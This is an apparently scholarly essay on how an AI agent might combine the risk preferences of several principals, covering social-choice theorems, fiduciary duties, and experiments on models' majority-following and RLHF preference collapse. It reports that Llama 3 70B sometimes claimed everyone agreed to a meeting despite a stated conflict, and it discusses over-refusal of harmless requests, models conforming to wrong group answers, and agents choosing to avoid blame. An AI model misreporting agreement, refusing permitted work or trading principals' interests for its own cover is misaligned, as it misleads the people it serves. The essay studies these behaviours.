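No rule has all five properties. When Peitler and Schlag weaken the fifth in a specific way, the only rule left is relative utilitarianism scaled to the options on offer. When they weaken the fourth instead, the only rule left is relative utilitarianism scaled to every possible option, including those not on offer.

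In the example of Ana, Ben and Cara, the dispute between majority and average becomes a dispute about which options should set the scale. If only the menu sets it, and the menu is the gamble and the sure 40, each person's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0. Adding up the scores is then the same as counting votes, and the gamble wins by 2 to 1. If the scale instead runs from getting nothing to getting 100, the scores are those calculated above, and the sure amount wins by 1.66 to 1.5.

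Peitler and Schlag borrow an example that favours the wider scale. Four of five children prefer an option that gives them 1,001 toys each over one that gives them 1,000, but the fifth child will die under the first option and be cured under the second. If each child's preferences are scaled only to the options on the menu, the first option wins by four to one. If the scale also includes possible outcomes in which the other children die, the extra toy counts for very little.

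Even the wider scale treats the distance between each person's worst and best outcomes as equally important, so a rich person who would barely notice 100 counts as much as someone who needs it for rent. Relative utilitarianism makes the comparison between people explicit and easy to calculate, but it still needs a moral defense.

### When people disagree about the odds

The running example gives the odds, but the odds of investments and business decisions are rarely stated, so people may disagree about them. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that Harsanyi's fixed weights no longer serve principals well when the principals hold different beliefs.

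In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, each then expects

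0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Both prefer this bet to an equal split. But no agent with fixed weights would carry it out, because the colour does not affect anyone's utility from cake.

Critch and Russell prove that an *efficient* policy, one that cannot be improved for one principal without making it worse for another by their own lights, must maximise

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

at every step. E₁ is the utility that the first principal would expect from an action, given her own beliefs and what the agent has seen. P₁ is the probability that she originally gave to the agent's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10. An efficient agent therefore shifts weight toward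 the principals whose predictions come true. If they share the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal, the weights stay put and Harsanyi's formula returns.

The shift can be large even when the disagreement is small. Suppose Kate thinks a fund has a 60% chance of rising in any given month, and Nate thinks the chance is 50%. After ten rises in a row, Kate's weight is about 6.2 times Nate's (1.2¹⁰). If the fund rises in only six of the ten months, her weight is about 1.2 times his.

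It is doubtful that principals should want such an agent. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while the split produces 40. Alice and Bob prefer the bet only because each is confident that the other is wrong. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own, which is a strong assumption about people who have just discovered that they disagree so sharply. The arrangement also relies on the loser to honour it after the bet is settled.

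Economists have proved that an agent that forms its own view of the odds, maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must let one person decide whenever beliefs differ. Danan and colleagues later allowed each person a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, and found that the agent can give everyone some weight only if the ranges overlap. Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2026) shows that overlap is not enough if people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. If Kate and Nate both take every probability from 50% to 70% seriously, but Kate finds 60% the most plausible and Nate 59%, the agent must ignore one of them.

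These results suggest that an agent should not be required to follow a unanimous preference when people hold it for incompatible reasons. One option is for the agent to follow unanimous preferences only when the principals also share the relevant beliefs. Peitler and Schlag list several proposals that weaken the Pareto principle, and others that relax the requirements for a rational agent.

### When everyone prefers a plan that is sure to turn out worse

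Harsanyi's theorem can also fail when everybody agrees on the odds. Suppose all three principals have the typical preferences in Allais's problem, which are inconsistent with maximising expected utility, whatever the utility function. The Pareto principle requires the agent to share those preferences, so the agent must either stop maximising expected utility or violate the principle by overruling all three principals.

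Allowing the agent to depart from expected utility does not remove every conflict. Return to Kate, whose certainty equivalent for the gamble is 35, and Nate, whose certainty equivalent is 45. One coin toss settles the result of either plan:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Kate gambles | Kate 100, Nate 40 | Kate 0, Nate 40 |
| Nate gambles | Kate 39, Nate 99 | Kate 39, Nate 0 |

Kate and Nate both prefer the plan in which Nate gambles. Kate gets a sure 39 instead of a gamble worth 35 to her, and Nate gets a gamble worth about 44.5 to him instead of a sure 40. But if we ignore who gets which amount, this plan is worse whether the coin lands heads or tails. Heads gives 99 and 39 instead of 100 and 40, and tails gives 39 and 0 instead of 40 and 0.

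In *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, Zuber and Fleurbaey (2022) prove that no criterion can at once be rational, respect individual preferences and evaluate riskless results without considering people's attitudes to risk. In the example, respecting Kate's and Nate's preferences means choosing the plan that is certain to produce the worse pair of payoffs. If attitudes to risk could affect how riskless results are evaluated, Nate's 0 might be treated as less bad than Kate's, because he was more willing to risk it.

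The philosopher Simon Blessenohl posed this dilemma for anyone who chooses for people with different attitudes to risk. *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes a solution based on the complaints each person could make. On this view, Nate would have little ground to complain if he ended up with nothing, since he preferred to take the chance.

An agent avoids the dilemma if all its principals always receive the same amount. A plan that pays less however the coin lands then pays each of them less, so they all reject it. They may still disagree about other plans because their attitudes to risk differ.

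### A fair chance

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum leaves no room for fairness. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates his point with one donated kidney and two patients who have an equal claim to it. Most people think the doctor should toss a coin. But if the kidney has a utility of 1 to whoever gets it, the patients' expected utilities sum to 1 + 0 = 1 when the doctor gives it to the first patient outright, and to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 when the doctor tosses a coin. Harsanyi's formula therefore ranks the two options equally.

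Judging the coin toss to be better also conflicts with a principle that Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance. Under this principle, two options are equally good if their results are equally good however things turn out. Whichever side the coin lands on, one patient gets the kidney and the other does not, which is just as good as giving it to one of them without a toss, so if the toss is better, State Dominance is false.

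The philosopher John Broome replies that the results are not the same. Losing a fair toss differs from being passed over, and a full description of the results should include that difference. Harsanyi's formula can then favour the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that this reply has some merit, but question whether the new descriptions can always let the formula favour the toss without contradiction.

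A 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. Buchak's theory, in its usual cautious form, implies that it is worth less. With the squared weight, each patient values the chance at only a quarter of the kidney's value, so a coin toss between two patients has a total value of 0.5 and ranks below giving the kidney directly to one of them. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that a theory in which people value chances for their own sake does better.

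Some philosophers and economists keep the Pareto principle but drop the requirement that the agent maximise expected utility. They measure each person's expected utility first and then prefer more equal distributions, so they favour the coin toss. Fleurbaey explains in *Assessing risky social situations* that anyone who prefers equality must choose between the Pareto principle and social rationality.

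People with equal chances can still get unequal results if their draws are separate. In the earlier example of ten people, each person faces the same lottery whether the group shares one coin flip or everyone has a separate one, so neither Harsanyi's formula nor a concern for equal chances gives a reason to prefer either arrangement. Someone who dislikes unequal results should prefer the shared flip, but someone who fears that everyone will lose should prefer separate flips.

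If Ana, Ben and Cara must share a draw, Diamond's argument suggests that the agent could compromise by tossing a coin to decide whether to gamble, which would give Cara an even chance of getting the option she prefers. Harsanyi's formula never ranks such a toss above the better of the two options.

### Lotteries that everyone can accept

An agent could also stop looking for the highest total and look for something that every principal finds good enough. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, give each person a minimum standard and ask whether any mixture of the options meets them all. Nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. They give this example:

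| Person | Value of option 1 | Value of option 2 | Value of option 3 | Minimum | Value of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Even when every option is unacceptable to at least one person, everyone may accept a lottery over the options, such as one that picks option 1 with a 25% chance, option 2 with 60% and option 3 with 15%. The agent doesn't need to know anyone's utilities to find a lottery everyone accepts, or to prove that none exists. It can propose lotteries and ask each person to accept or reject them. Sometimes none exists even for two people, for example if each insists on at least a 60% chance of a different option.

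The outcome depends largely on the minimum standards. Choo and colleagues note that people often judge a proposal against what would otherwise happen. If Ana, Ben and Cara would get the sure 40 by default, Cara will reject any mixture with some chance of the gamble, so only the sure 40 passes. If the gamble is the default, Ana and Ben will reject any mixture with some chance of the sure 40, so only the gamble passes. Requiring unanimous acceptance in a straightforward conflict therefore lets whoever sets the default decide the outcome.

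When no lottery is acceptable to everyone, the agent still has to choose something. In *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Teh and Goldberg (2026) consider a developer with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests, while the permissive version gives a harmful reply to 0.9% and refuses 3%. Sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version results in 0.46% harmful replies and 9.6% refusals, which satisfies a safety team that allows 0.5% harmful replies and a customer who allows 10% refusals. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, the cautious version must handle at least 75% of conversations, but the customer's limit allows it at most 58%, so no split satisfies both the regulator and the customer.

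Teh and Goldberg propose keeping the violations small. They measure a violation by how far the mixture is from one that would meet the person's standard. Adding up how far each person falls short of her minimum would not work, because multiplying her scores and her minimum by ten would make the shortfall ten times as large without changing any of her answers. An adjustable setting determines whether the average or the largest violation matters most. In the chatbot example, sending anywhere from 58% to 75% of conversations to the cautious version gives the same average violation, but putting any extra weight on large violations makes the midpoint the best choice. Two thirds of conversations then go to the cautious version, with about 0.37% harmful replies and 11% refusals. This way of measuring violations is another choice of common scale, since it treats one percentage point of traffic as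 equally serious for the regulator and the customer.

Mixing suits a chatbot because it has many separate conversations, so it will choose each option about as often as planned. When one draw decides for everyone, some people may find the result unacceptable even if they all accepted the mixture beforehand.

### What a trustee may do

Human trustees have long had to choose for beneficiaries who want different things. A trustee is a *fiduciary*, someone with a legal duty of loyalty and care toward the people she acts for. Benthall and Shekman suggest that designers can learn from two more specific duties, though they say it is unsettled how fiduciary law applies to computer systems.

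The *duty of impartiality* forbids a trustee to favour a beneficiary or to let her own interests influence how she balances the beneficiaries' interests, but it does not require equal treatment. Company directors, for example, may make decisions that affect different classes of shareholders unequally. The duty gives the agent considerable discretion, to be used in line with the purpose of the relationship. Ana, Ben and Cara's agent could therefore take the sure 40 if the money was for their retirement and the gamble if they had set it aside for speculation. It could not choose the gamble on the grounds that Ana renews its subscription.

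The *prudent investor rule* requires a trustee to invest according to modern portfolio theory, which weighs the return of a whole portfolio against its risk. The rule largely replaces the beneficiaries' own preferences with a professional standard. For example, Benthall and Shekman note that a trustee is not necessarily obliged to divest from certain companies when a beneficiary wants this for political reasons. Under such a standard, the agent would begin by checking what share of the fund was at stake and whether the rest of the portfolio offset the risk, rather than by averaging 44, 42 and 15.

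A professional standard avoids comparisons between people and gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. However, it ignores differences in people's risk attitudes, a drawback that Clatterbuck and colleagues associate with off-the-shelf tools. Cara gets the same treatment whether her certainty equivalent is 15 or 45. A professional standard also requires an accepted theory of good practice, which exists for investing but not for most of the decisions people might delegate to an agent.

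### The case against aggregating preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should not treat people's combined preferences as the target for AI systems at all. One reason is that preferences are only evidence about what matters. Users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but think on reflection that copyright holders should have a veto. Similarly, Cara's 15 might reflect a considered view about her security or merely a dislike of one imaginary coin toss, and averaging it with the other two numbers treats both cases alike.

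They also doubt that people have the complete and comparable utilities that a weighted sum requires. Some options are too hard for a person to rank even for herself, and comparing her losses with someone else's requires a moral argument that utility theory cannot supply.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single powerful system optimising the preferences of all humanity would face an intractable calculation, and that no developer has an incentive to build such a system impartially. These are serious problems at that scale but hardly affect an agent managing a joint account for three people.

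One proposed alternative to aggregation is for AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected negotiate and could justify to one another. Ana, Ben and Cara might agree that the agent may never risk more than a tenth of their savings without everyone's consent. They could agree to this without deciding how Cara's losses compare with Ana's, and it would settle many later choices.

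One objection is that people may fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent can follow norms that people *would* agree to, that people can often use separate systems when their choices barely affect one another, and that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on one scale for everyone's preferences. Separate systems don't help with a shared draw, because there is only one choice to make. Hypothetical agreement is also not fully neutral, because what people would agree to depends on what happens if they don't agree. If the default is the sure 40, for example, Cara has no reason to give way.

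A defender of Harsanyi could add that if an agent maximises expected utility and never overrules its principals when they are unanimous, it acts as if it had weights, even if nobody discusses them. The principals might prefer to know what those weights are. This reply works only if the agent should maximise expected utility, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that rationality requires this. But they do not object to all aggregation. A vote can be a sensible procedure when people have good reason to adopt it, even if winning the vote is not what makes an option right.

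Developers already aggregate preferences when they train models on the judgements of many human raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual method is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, but a model trained this way won't necessarily side with the majority of its own principals.

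## Whether models follow the majority or the most common preference

An agent that isn't told how to combine several people's preferences may still consistently lean one way in its choices, as people do. When Eijkelenboom and colleagues made students responsible for three strangers instead of one, the students' choices moved toward the most common preference. In a language model, a shift toward "what most people want" could reflect any of four tendencies, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

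### Five principals and one fund

Suppose five people own a fund together. Their agent decides what share of it to put into risky assets, which have a higher expected return than cash. The owners want 10%, 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% in risky assets. The most common preference is 10%, the median is 40% and the mean is 46%. No preference has a majority, because no more than two owners want the same share.

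The agent might follow the majority of the named principals. No share is the first choice of a majority, so the agent would have to compare the shares two at a time. If everyone prefers shares closer to their own favourite, 40% wins every comparison. The agent might instead follow the largest group and choose 10%, although the other three owners want at least 40%. It might also ignore the stated figures and use what people in general prefer, or copy other agents.

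The table shows what each tendency would produce, along with some rival explanations, if a typical saver would put 65% at risk and other agents have chosen 25%. The second group reverses the first group's preferences, so someone who wanted 10% now wants 90%.

| What the agent does | Owners want 10, 10, 40, 70, 100 | Owners want 90, 90, 60, 30, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the majority in each paired vote | 40 | 60 |
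| Sides with the largest faction | 10 | 90 |
| Falls back on the typical saver | 65 | 65 |
| Copies other agents | 25 | 25 |
| Takes the mean | 46 | 54 |
| Defers to the most cautious owner | 10 | 0 |
| Maximises expected value | 100 | 100 |

An answer of 10% for the first group could mean that the agent sided with the largest faction or that it deferred to the most cautious owner. The agent's answer for the second group distinguishes between these explanations. A choice between a sure amount and a single gamble cannot show whether an agent follows the majority or the largest faction, because when there are only two options, the more popular one always has a majority.

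There appears to be no published experiment in which a model learns several people's attitudes to risk and must choose one lottery for all of them. The closest studies test parts of the problem.

### Group recommendations with no stated rule

Recommender systems for groups, which suggest one film or restaurant to several people, have to combine preferences but usually involve no lotteries. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, created 1,500 imaginary groups of four people and gave each person random ratings, from 0 to 100, for 25, 50 or 75 unnamed items. They asked four small open models for a top-ten list and an explanation, without saying how to combine the ratings. They then scored how closely each list matched the lists that four simple rules would produce, with 1 as a perfect match. The scores for 75 items were:

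| Model | Highest total rating | Most ratings above a threshold | Highest single rating | Highest minimum rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Random list | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The threshold rule is the closest of the four to a majority vote, because it counts supporters and ignores how strongly they feel. For all three numbers of items, it matched every model's lists less closely than the highest-total rule did. The highest-minimum rule, which protects the worst-off person, matched least closely. Gemma was unusual in that its lists for 25 and 50 items were closest to the rule that picks the highest single rating. The differences are modest, partly because an item with a high total usually has many high ratings too.

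These results are therefore weak evidence against majority-following in small models. We would also expect them from a model that maximised expected value, since the item with the highest total rating also has the highest expected rating for a random group member.

A model that always adds up ratings can choose different options depending on how people rate the options other than their favourites. Suppose the fund's five owners rate every possible share. If each gives 100 to her favourite and 0 to everything else, the highest total goes to 10%, the mode of their favourites. If ratings fall in proportion to the distance from the favourite, it goes to 40%, the median. If they fall with the square of the distance, it goes to 46%, the mean. An experimenter who recorded only the owners' favourites could therefore mistake this model for one that follows the mode, the median or the mean.

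The models' explanations don't show which rule they followed. Gemma mentioned averaging in 74% to 84% of its explanations, even for the numbers of items where another rule fit its lists better. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations appealed to popularity without defining it, for example by claiming that the group liked the items. A model could give that explanation after following any of these rules.

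Two earlier papers also found that models favour totals, according to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026). Unlike people, models that were asked to allocate resources fairly tended to maximise overall welfare rather than spread the benefits equally. Maximising expected value would explain this tendency equally well.

A developer can also train a model to choose the rule. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) trained two small models on data built from 890 human judgements of whether a group recommendation was fair, would satisfy the group and would win its agreement. Their system works out what six rules would recommend, predicts how people would judge each result and picks the best. In a test with 284 people, it received the highest average score for group consensus. But the training judgements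 came from people rating groups they did not belong to. Such a system relies, less obviously, on the views of people in general, because it uses the rule that outsiders tend to approve of.

### Preferences that the data leave open

In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested three current models on cases where two common rules for combining preferences disagreed and nobody had said which to use. The models still committed to one joint choice in 93% to 98% of these cases.

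Hosseini and colleagues tested a simpler skill: noticing when a question about preferences has no definite answer. In one task, they asked models how many people prefer option *a* to option *b*. When 50 people had each ranked all 50 options, GPT-5.2 always counted correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 70% of the time. When people had ranked only some of the options, accuracy fell to 40%, 10% and 30% respectively. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, was never right in either case.

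Many of the errors had the same cause. The number in 89% of Gemini's wrong answers, 83% of GPT-5.2's and 43% of Claude's matched the result of assuming that anyone who ranked *a* and left out *b* prefers *a* to *b*. This assumption is often reasonable, since people tend to list what they like, but it favors options that many people mention.

This could lead models to drift toward the largest faction. Suppose each of the fund's five owners names only her favourite share. Two name 10%, one names 40%, and the other two name neither. On the models' assumption, those last two don't count for either side, so 10% beats 40% by two votes to one. But both would probably prefer 40% to 10%, and with their votes 40% would win by three to two. Hosseini and colleagues did not ask models to act on their counts, so this is only a possible cause of drift.

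A model that reports 40% as the group's preference has also made an assumption the owners haven't confirmed. The owner who wants 100% might think half-measures are pointless and prefer 10% to 40%, in which case 10% would beat 40% by three votes to two. The five favourites are not enough to determine the result, so a careful agent would ask the owners how they rank the other options.

Counting also gets harder as groups grow. With 100 people and complete rankings, accuracy was 57% for Gemini, 40% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for Claude. Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by the size of the task, but did not help with questions that had no definite answer, because the models built their assumptions into the programs.

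Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped in some tasks but could also make a model too hesitant. One task asked whether a chain of stated comparisons settled which of two items a person preferred. Claude's accuracy on the questions with a definite answer fell from 100% to 33% when this option was added. Hosseini and colleagues warn that models used in public deliberation could report an artificial consensus. Their questions about preferences involve no probabilities, so maximising expected value cannot explain the errors.

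### Users who give conflicting instructions

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how 26 models handle requests from several people at once in three office scenarios: following instructions from colleagues of different rank, guarding confidential records and scheduling meetings. They describe the agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, within limits set by office policy. But the scenarios fix the weights in advance. When instructions conflict, for example, only the higher-ranking person's instruction counts.

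The best models usually identified correctly whose instructions to follow. On a scale where 100 is perfect and wrongly accepting or rejecting a request lowers the score, Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored 96.9, while GPT-5.4 scored 74.4. But the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed than when they agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%.

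These errors show that models struggle when users disagree, but not which side the models favour. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without a clear rule may favour assertive wording or roles that appear often, which would resemble siding with the largest faction. They did not test this. Their first scenario could test it if one, two or five junior employees opposed the same instruction from a manager. Rank alone determines the right answer, so a model that makes more mistakes as the opposition grows is responding to how many people object.

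Scheduling was harder. The most successful model, GLM-5.3, found a time that suited all required participants in 80.1% of cases, and success fell as groups grew. Llama 3 70B sometimes reported that everyone had agreed even though one participant had stated a conflict. If an agent did this with the fund, an owner might not learn that anyone had overruled her.

### Falling back on a typical person

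An agent that knows nothing about its principal has to guess, and it can reasonably assume that the principal wants what most people would want. In the token game, Mikaelson and colleagues told models only that the beneficiary was a human, so the extra caution of Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 may have reflected such a guess. This caution would count as drift only if it persisted after the model had learned what the person wanted.

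Ellis and Huang's agents predicted each person's choices more accurately after seeing some of that person's earlier choices, so the agents used that information. But the accuracy figures do not show whether the agents' remaining wrong predictions tended to match the typical choice.

A model that falls back on the typical person's attitude to risk is also easy to confuse with one that follows its own default. Buchanan and Foster found that every model they tested showed a systematic attitude to risk when the instruction left the tradeoff open. An agent that receives five conflicting figures may also treat the tradeoff as open and apply its own default. Sun and colleagues' six models fell in a narrow band near the human average, which is consistent with either explanation.

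Changing who the principals are is one way to tell whether an agent is guessing what such people typically want or following a fixed default. If the five owners are professional traders, an agent that guesses should take more risk, while an agent with a fixed default should not. Some models have a default that differs from what most people prefer. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral in the token game even when a human received the tokens, whereas most people are risk-averse. Such an agent might put the whole fund at risk whether or not the owners were traders, which would match the preference of only the owner who wanted 100%.

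### Copying other agents

The clearest evidence that models follow popular opinion comes from groups of agents. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two opinions at random. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone's current opinions and chose its own again. The agents had no reason to prefer either opinion, and the prompt did not tell them to agree.

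In groups of 50, the agents had updated their opinions ten times each on average when the simulation ended. By then, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo had reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all the models, one formula approximated the probability that an agent would choose the first opinion:

P = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

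Here *m* is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the *majority force*. When it is 0, the agent ignores the group and chooses at random. When it is above 1, small leads grow. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, *m* is 0.2. An agent with a majority force of 1 then picks that opinion about 60% of the time, which matches the opinion's share of the group. With a force of 3.75, the agent picks it 82% of the time.

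Most models followed the majority less strongly as groups grew, and beyond a certain size the agents could no longer reach agreement in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Maximising expected value cannot explain these results, because the two opinions were equally good and agreement earned no reward. But because there were only two options, the experiment cannot show whether agents follow a majority or just the most common opinion. The agents also saw each other's opinions rather than the wishes of people they served, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

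More recent work by the same group tests whether models also conform when there is a reason not to. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two papers that have not yet passed peer review. In one, models compared the lengths of lines and did similar visual tasks. They were always right alone, but began to give wrong answers after reading a group's wrong answers. They conformed more to groups of scientists or judges than to groups of children or chatbots. Treating other people's answers as evidence can improve a chooser's expected accuracy, so some conformity is compatible with maximising expected value. Conforming is a mistake for a chooser that is always right alone, although a model may lack information about its own reliability.

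The other paper used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions on topics such as environmental policy. Groups of 50 agents often settled on positions against their own leanings because early interactions had created a false majority. A few agents programmed never to change position could shift the whole group, and the group kept its new position after the researchers removed those agents.

If each of the fund's owners had her own agent, and the agents could see each other's proposals, the agents might all move to 10% because it was the most common proposal. The owners would still disagree, and their agents would no longer represent them. Nobody has tested this with risk attitudes. Mikaelson and colleagues came closest when they added the claim that most people choose the certain amount to some versions of the token game, but the published figures do not isolate the claim's effect.

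### How training could favour the popular answer

Developers commonly train a model on human judgements in two stages. They first fit a reward, a score for each answer, to raters' choices between pairs of answers. They then train the model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, which is the model as it was before this second stage.

Under the usual assumptions, if a share *p* of raters prefer one answer to another, the fitted rewards differ by ln(p/(1 − p)). If 60% of raters prefer the sure 40 to the gamble, the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The policy that best balances reward and penalty then has

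odds of the safe option after training = odds before training × 1.5^(1/λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 1, a model that started out choosing each option half the time ends up choosing the safe one 60% of the time, like the raters. With a weight of 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model chooses the safe option 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), which derives this result, concludes that such training vastly overrepresents the majority preference.

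With no penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Xiao and colleagues named this outcome *preference collapse* and showed that it mostly affects groups that are underrepresented among the raters.

The model's starting point can matter as much as the raters do:

| Penalty weight | Started at 50% safe | Started at 20% safe | Started at 1% safe |
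|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 37% |

In the last column, the trained model still prefers the gamble, although most raters do not. *Collapse* can therefore favour a minority's preference if the reference model already favoured it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces the problem to the reference model and reports the effect in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. It adds that replacing the usual penalty with another from the same general family does not prevent the effect.

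Researchers disagree about what the penalty does. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), developers commonly add it to preserve the variety of the original model's answers. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with it expressed a limited range of political views, and they blame the penalty for the loss of variety. The formula allows both effects, because a weak penalty exaggerates the raters' majority and a strong one preserves whatever bias the reference model had.

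With more than two options, the answer that training favours may not be the most common first choice. Suppose five raters have the same views as the fund's owners and compare 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% in pairs, always preferring the share closer to their own favourite. Counting ties as half a win, 40% wins 9.5 comparisons, 70% wins 8.5, 10% wins 7.5 and 100% wins 4.5. If the raters see every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options in this order, with 10%, the most common first choice, in third place. Training with a small penalty weight would then push the model toward 40%.

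### Averaging people who disagree

Designers could also average people's preferences before the system makes any choices. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for the Moral Machine, a project in which millions of people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars. They described each person's preferences as a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome. For investments, the features might be the expected return and the worst possible loss. The designer averages the weights across the population, and the system picks the option that scores higher under those averages.

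Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, show that averaging the weights favours the majority more than it appears to. The average reflects both sides' weights, but each choice still goes entirely to one side. They consider two groups, each with members who all agree with one another. If the groups disagree about half of all choices, their model implies that a minority of 40% gets its way in about 37% of the disputed cases. If they disagree about five choices in six, the figure falls to about 26%.

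Feffer and colleagues give every list of weights the same overall size, which removes differences in how strongly people feel, and the result depends on this. Averaging certainty equivalents keeps those differences, so Cara's strong preference outweighed two mild ones.

Misreporting hurts the minority further. If both groups can exaggerate their preferences, the majority wins every disputed case whenever there is an outcome in which neither group gains by changing its report. Feffer and colleagues discuss taking medians instead, or drawing one person at random and following her preferences. The random draw removes any reason to lie and gives each group influence in proportion to its size, but it would create a one in five chance of putting the whole fund at risk.

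### Objections to the training account

Preference collapse concerns the people who rated a model's answers, not the principals named in an agent's prompt. It could explain why a model falls back on what people at large prefer, but not by itself why a model would side with three of five named owners. Raters would also have to judge how an assistant settles disputes among its users. If 60% of them favoured putting the matter to a vote, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 could produce a model that does so 98% of the time. However, Yang and colleagues point out that training data normally contain only one user, so developers may have few such judgements.

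A 60–40 split in favor of the safe option can also mean that 60% of raters firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the gamble, or that every rater is nearly indifferent and picks it 60% of the time. The fitted reward is the same in both cases, but a model that always picks the safe option overrides a minority only in the first. On a factual question where the 40% are mistaken, always giving the majority's answer is better than reproducing the split.

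The evidence on money gambles does not fit the account well. Most people are risk-averse, so a model that had collapsed onto the majority preference should be clearly cautious. Ouyang and colleagues found strong caution in a small model they had trained to behave well, but OpenAI's full-size models moved toward risk neutrality over successive generations. Other training seems to have outweighed any tendency to follow the majority of raters. Maximising expected value explains these models' choices better than following popular preferences does.

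## Whether agents choose so as to avoid blame

An agent that sides with most of its principals can defend itself if the result is bad, because it did what most of them wanted. It has a similar defence if it takes the safe option or leaves things as they were. An agent shows *blame avoidance* if its choice changes with who could be held responsible while the payoffs stay the same. This can leave a principal worse off. If Nate values the gamble on 100 or nothing at 45, an agent that takes the sure 40 for him to avoid being blamed for a zero leaves him worse off by 5.

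### A test with fixed payoffs

Suppose an agent knows Nate's certainty equivalent and has to choose for him. In one version of the prompt, Nate will see only how much money arrives. In the other, he will also receive a record that names the agent as the decider and shows the option it turned down. The payoffs and odds are the same in both, so if the agent takes the sure 40 more often when there is a record, the record must be the cause.

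Even then, an agent might be more careful because mentioning a record suggests that the money matters, not because the agent is avoiding blame. A control version could mention an equally detailed record that doesn't identify the decider. Another version could say that Nate never complains about losses but always complains about missed gains. An agent that avoids blame should then gamble more, while one that has only become more careful should still take the 40. Mikaelson and colleagues announced a review in some versions of their token game, but their published figures do not isolate its effect.

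Without such a test, an agent's behaviour is weak evidence, because every sign of blame avoidance also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | How it could reduce blame | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the safe option | Nobody suffers a visible loss | The principal is risk-averse |
| Doing nothing | The agent seems to have allowed a bad result, not caused it | The existing arrangement may reflect an earlier decision, and changing it may be hard to undo |
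| Handing the choice back | The principal made the final decision | The agent knows too little to choose well |
| Citing the majority | The agent shares responsibility with everyone who agreed | Following the majority can be a fair rule |

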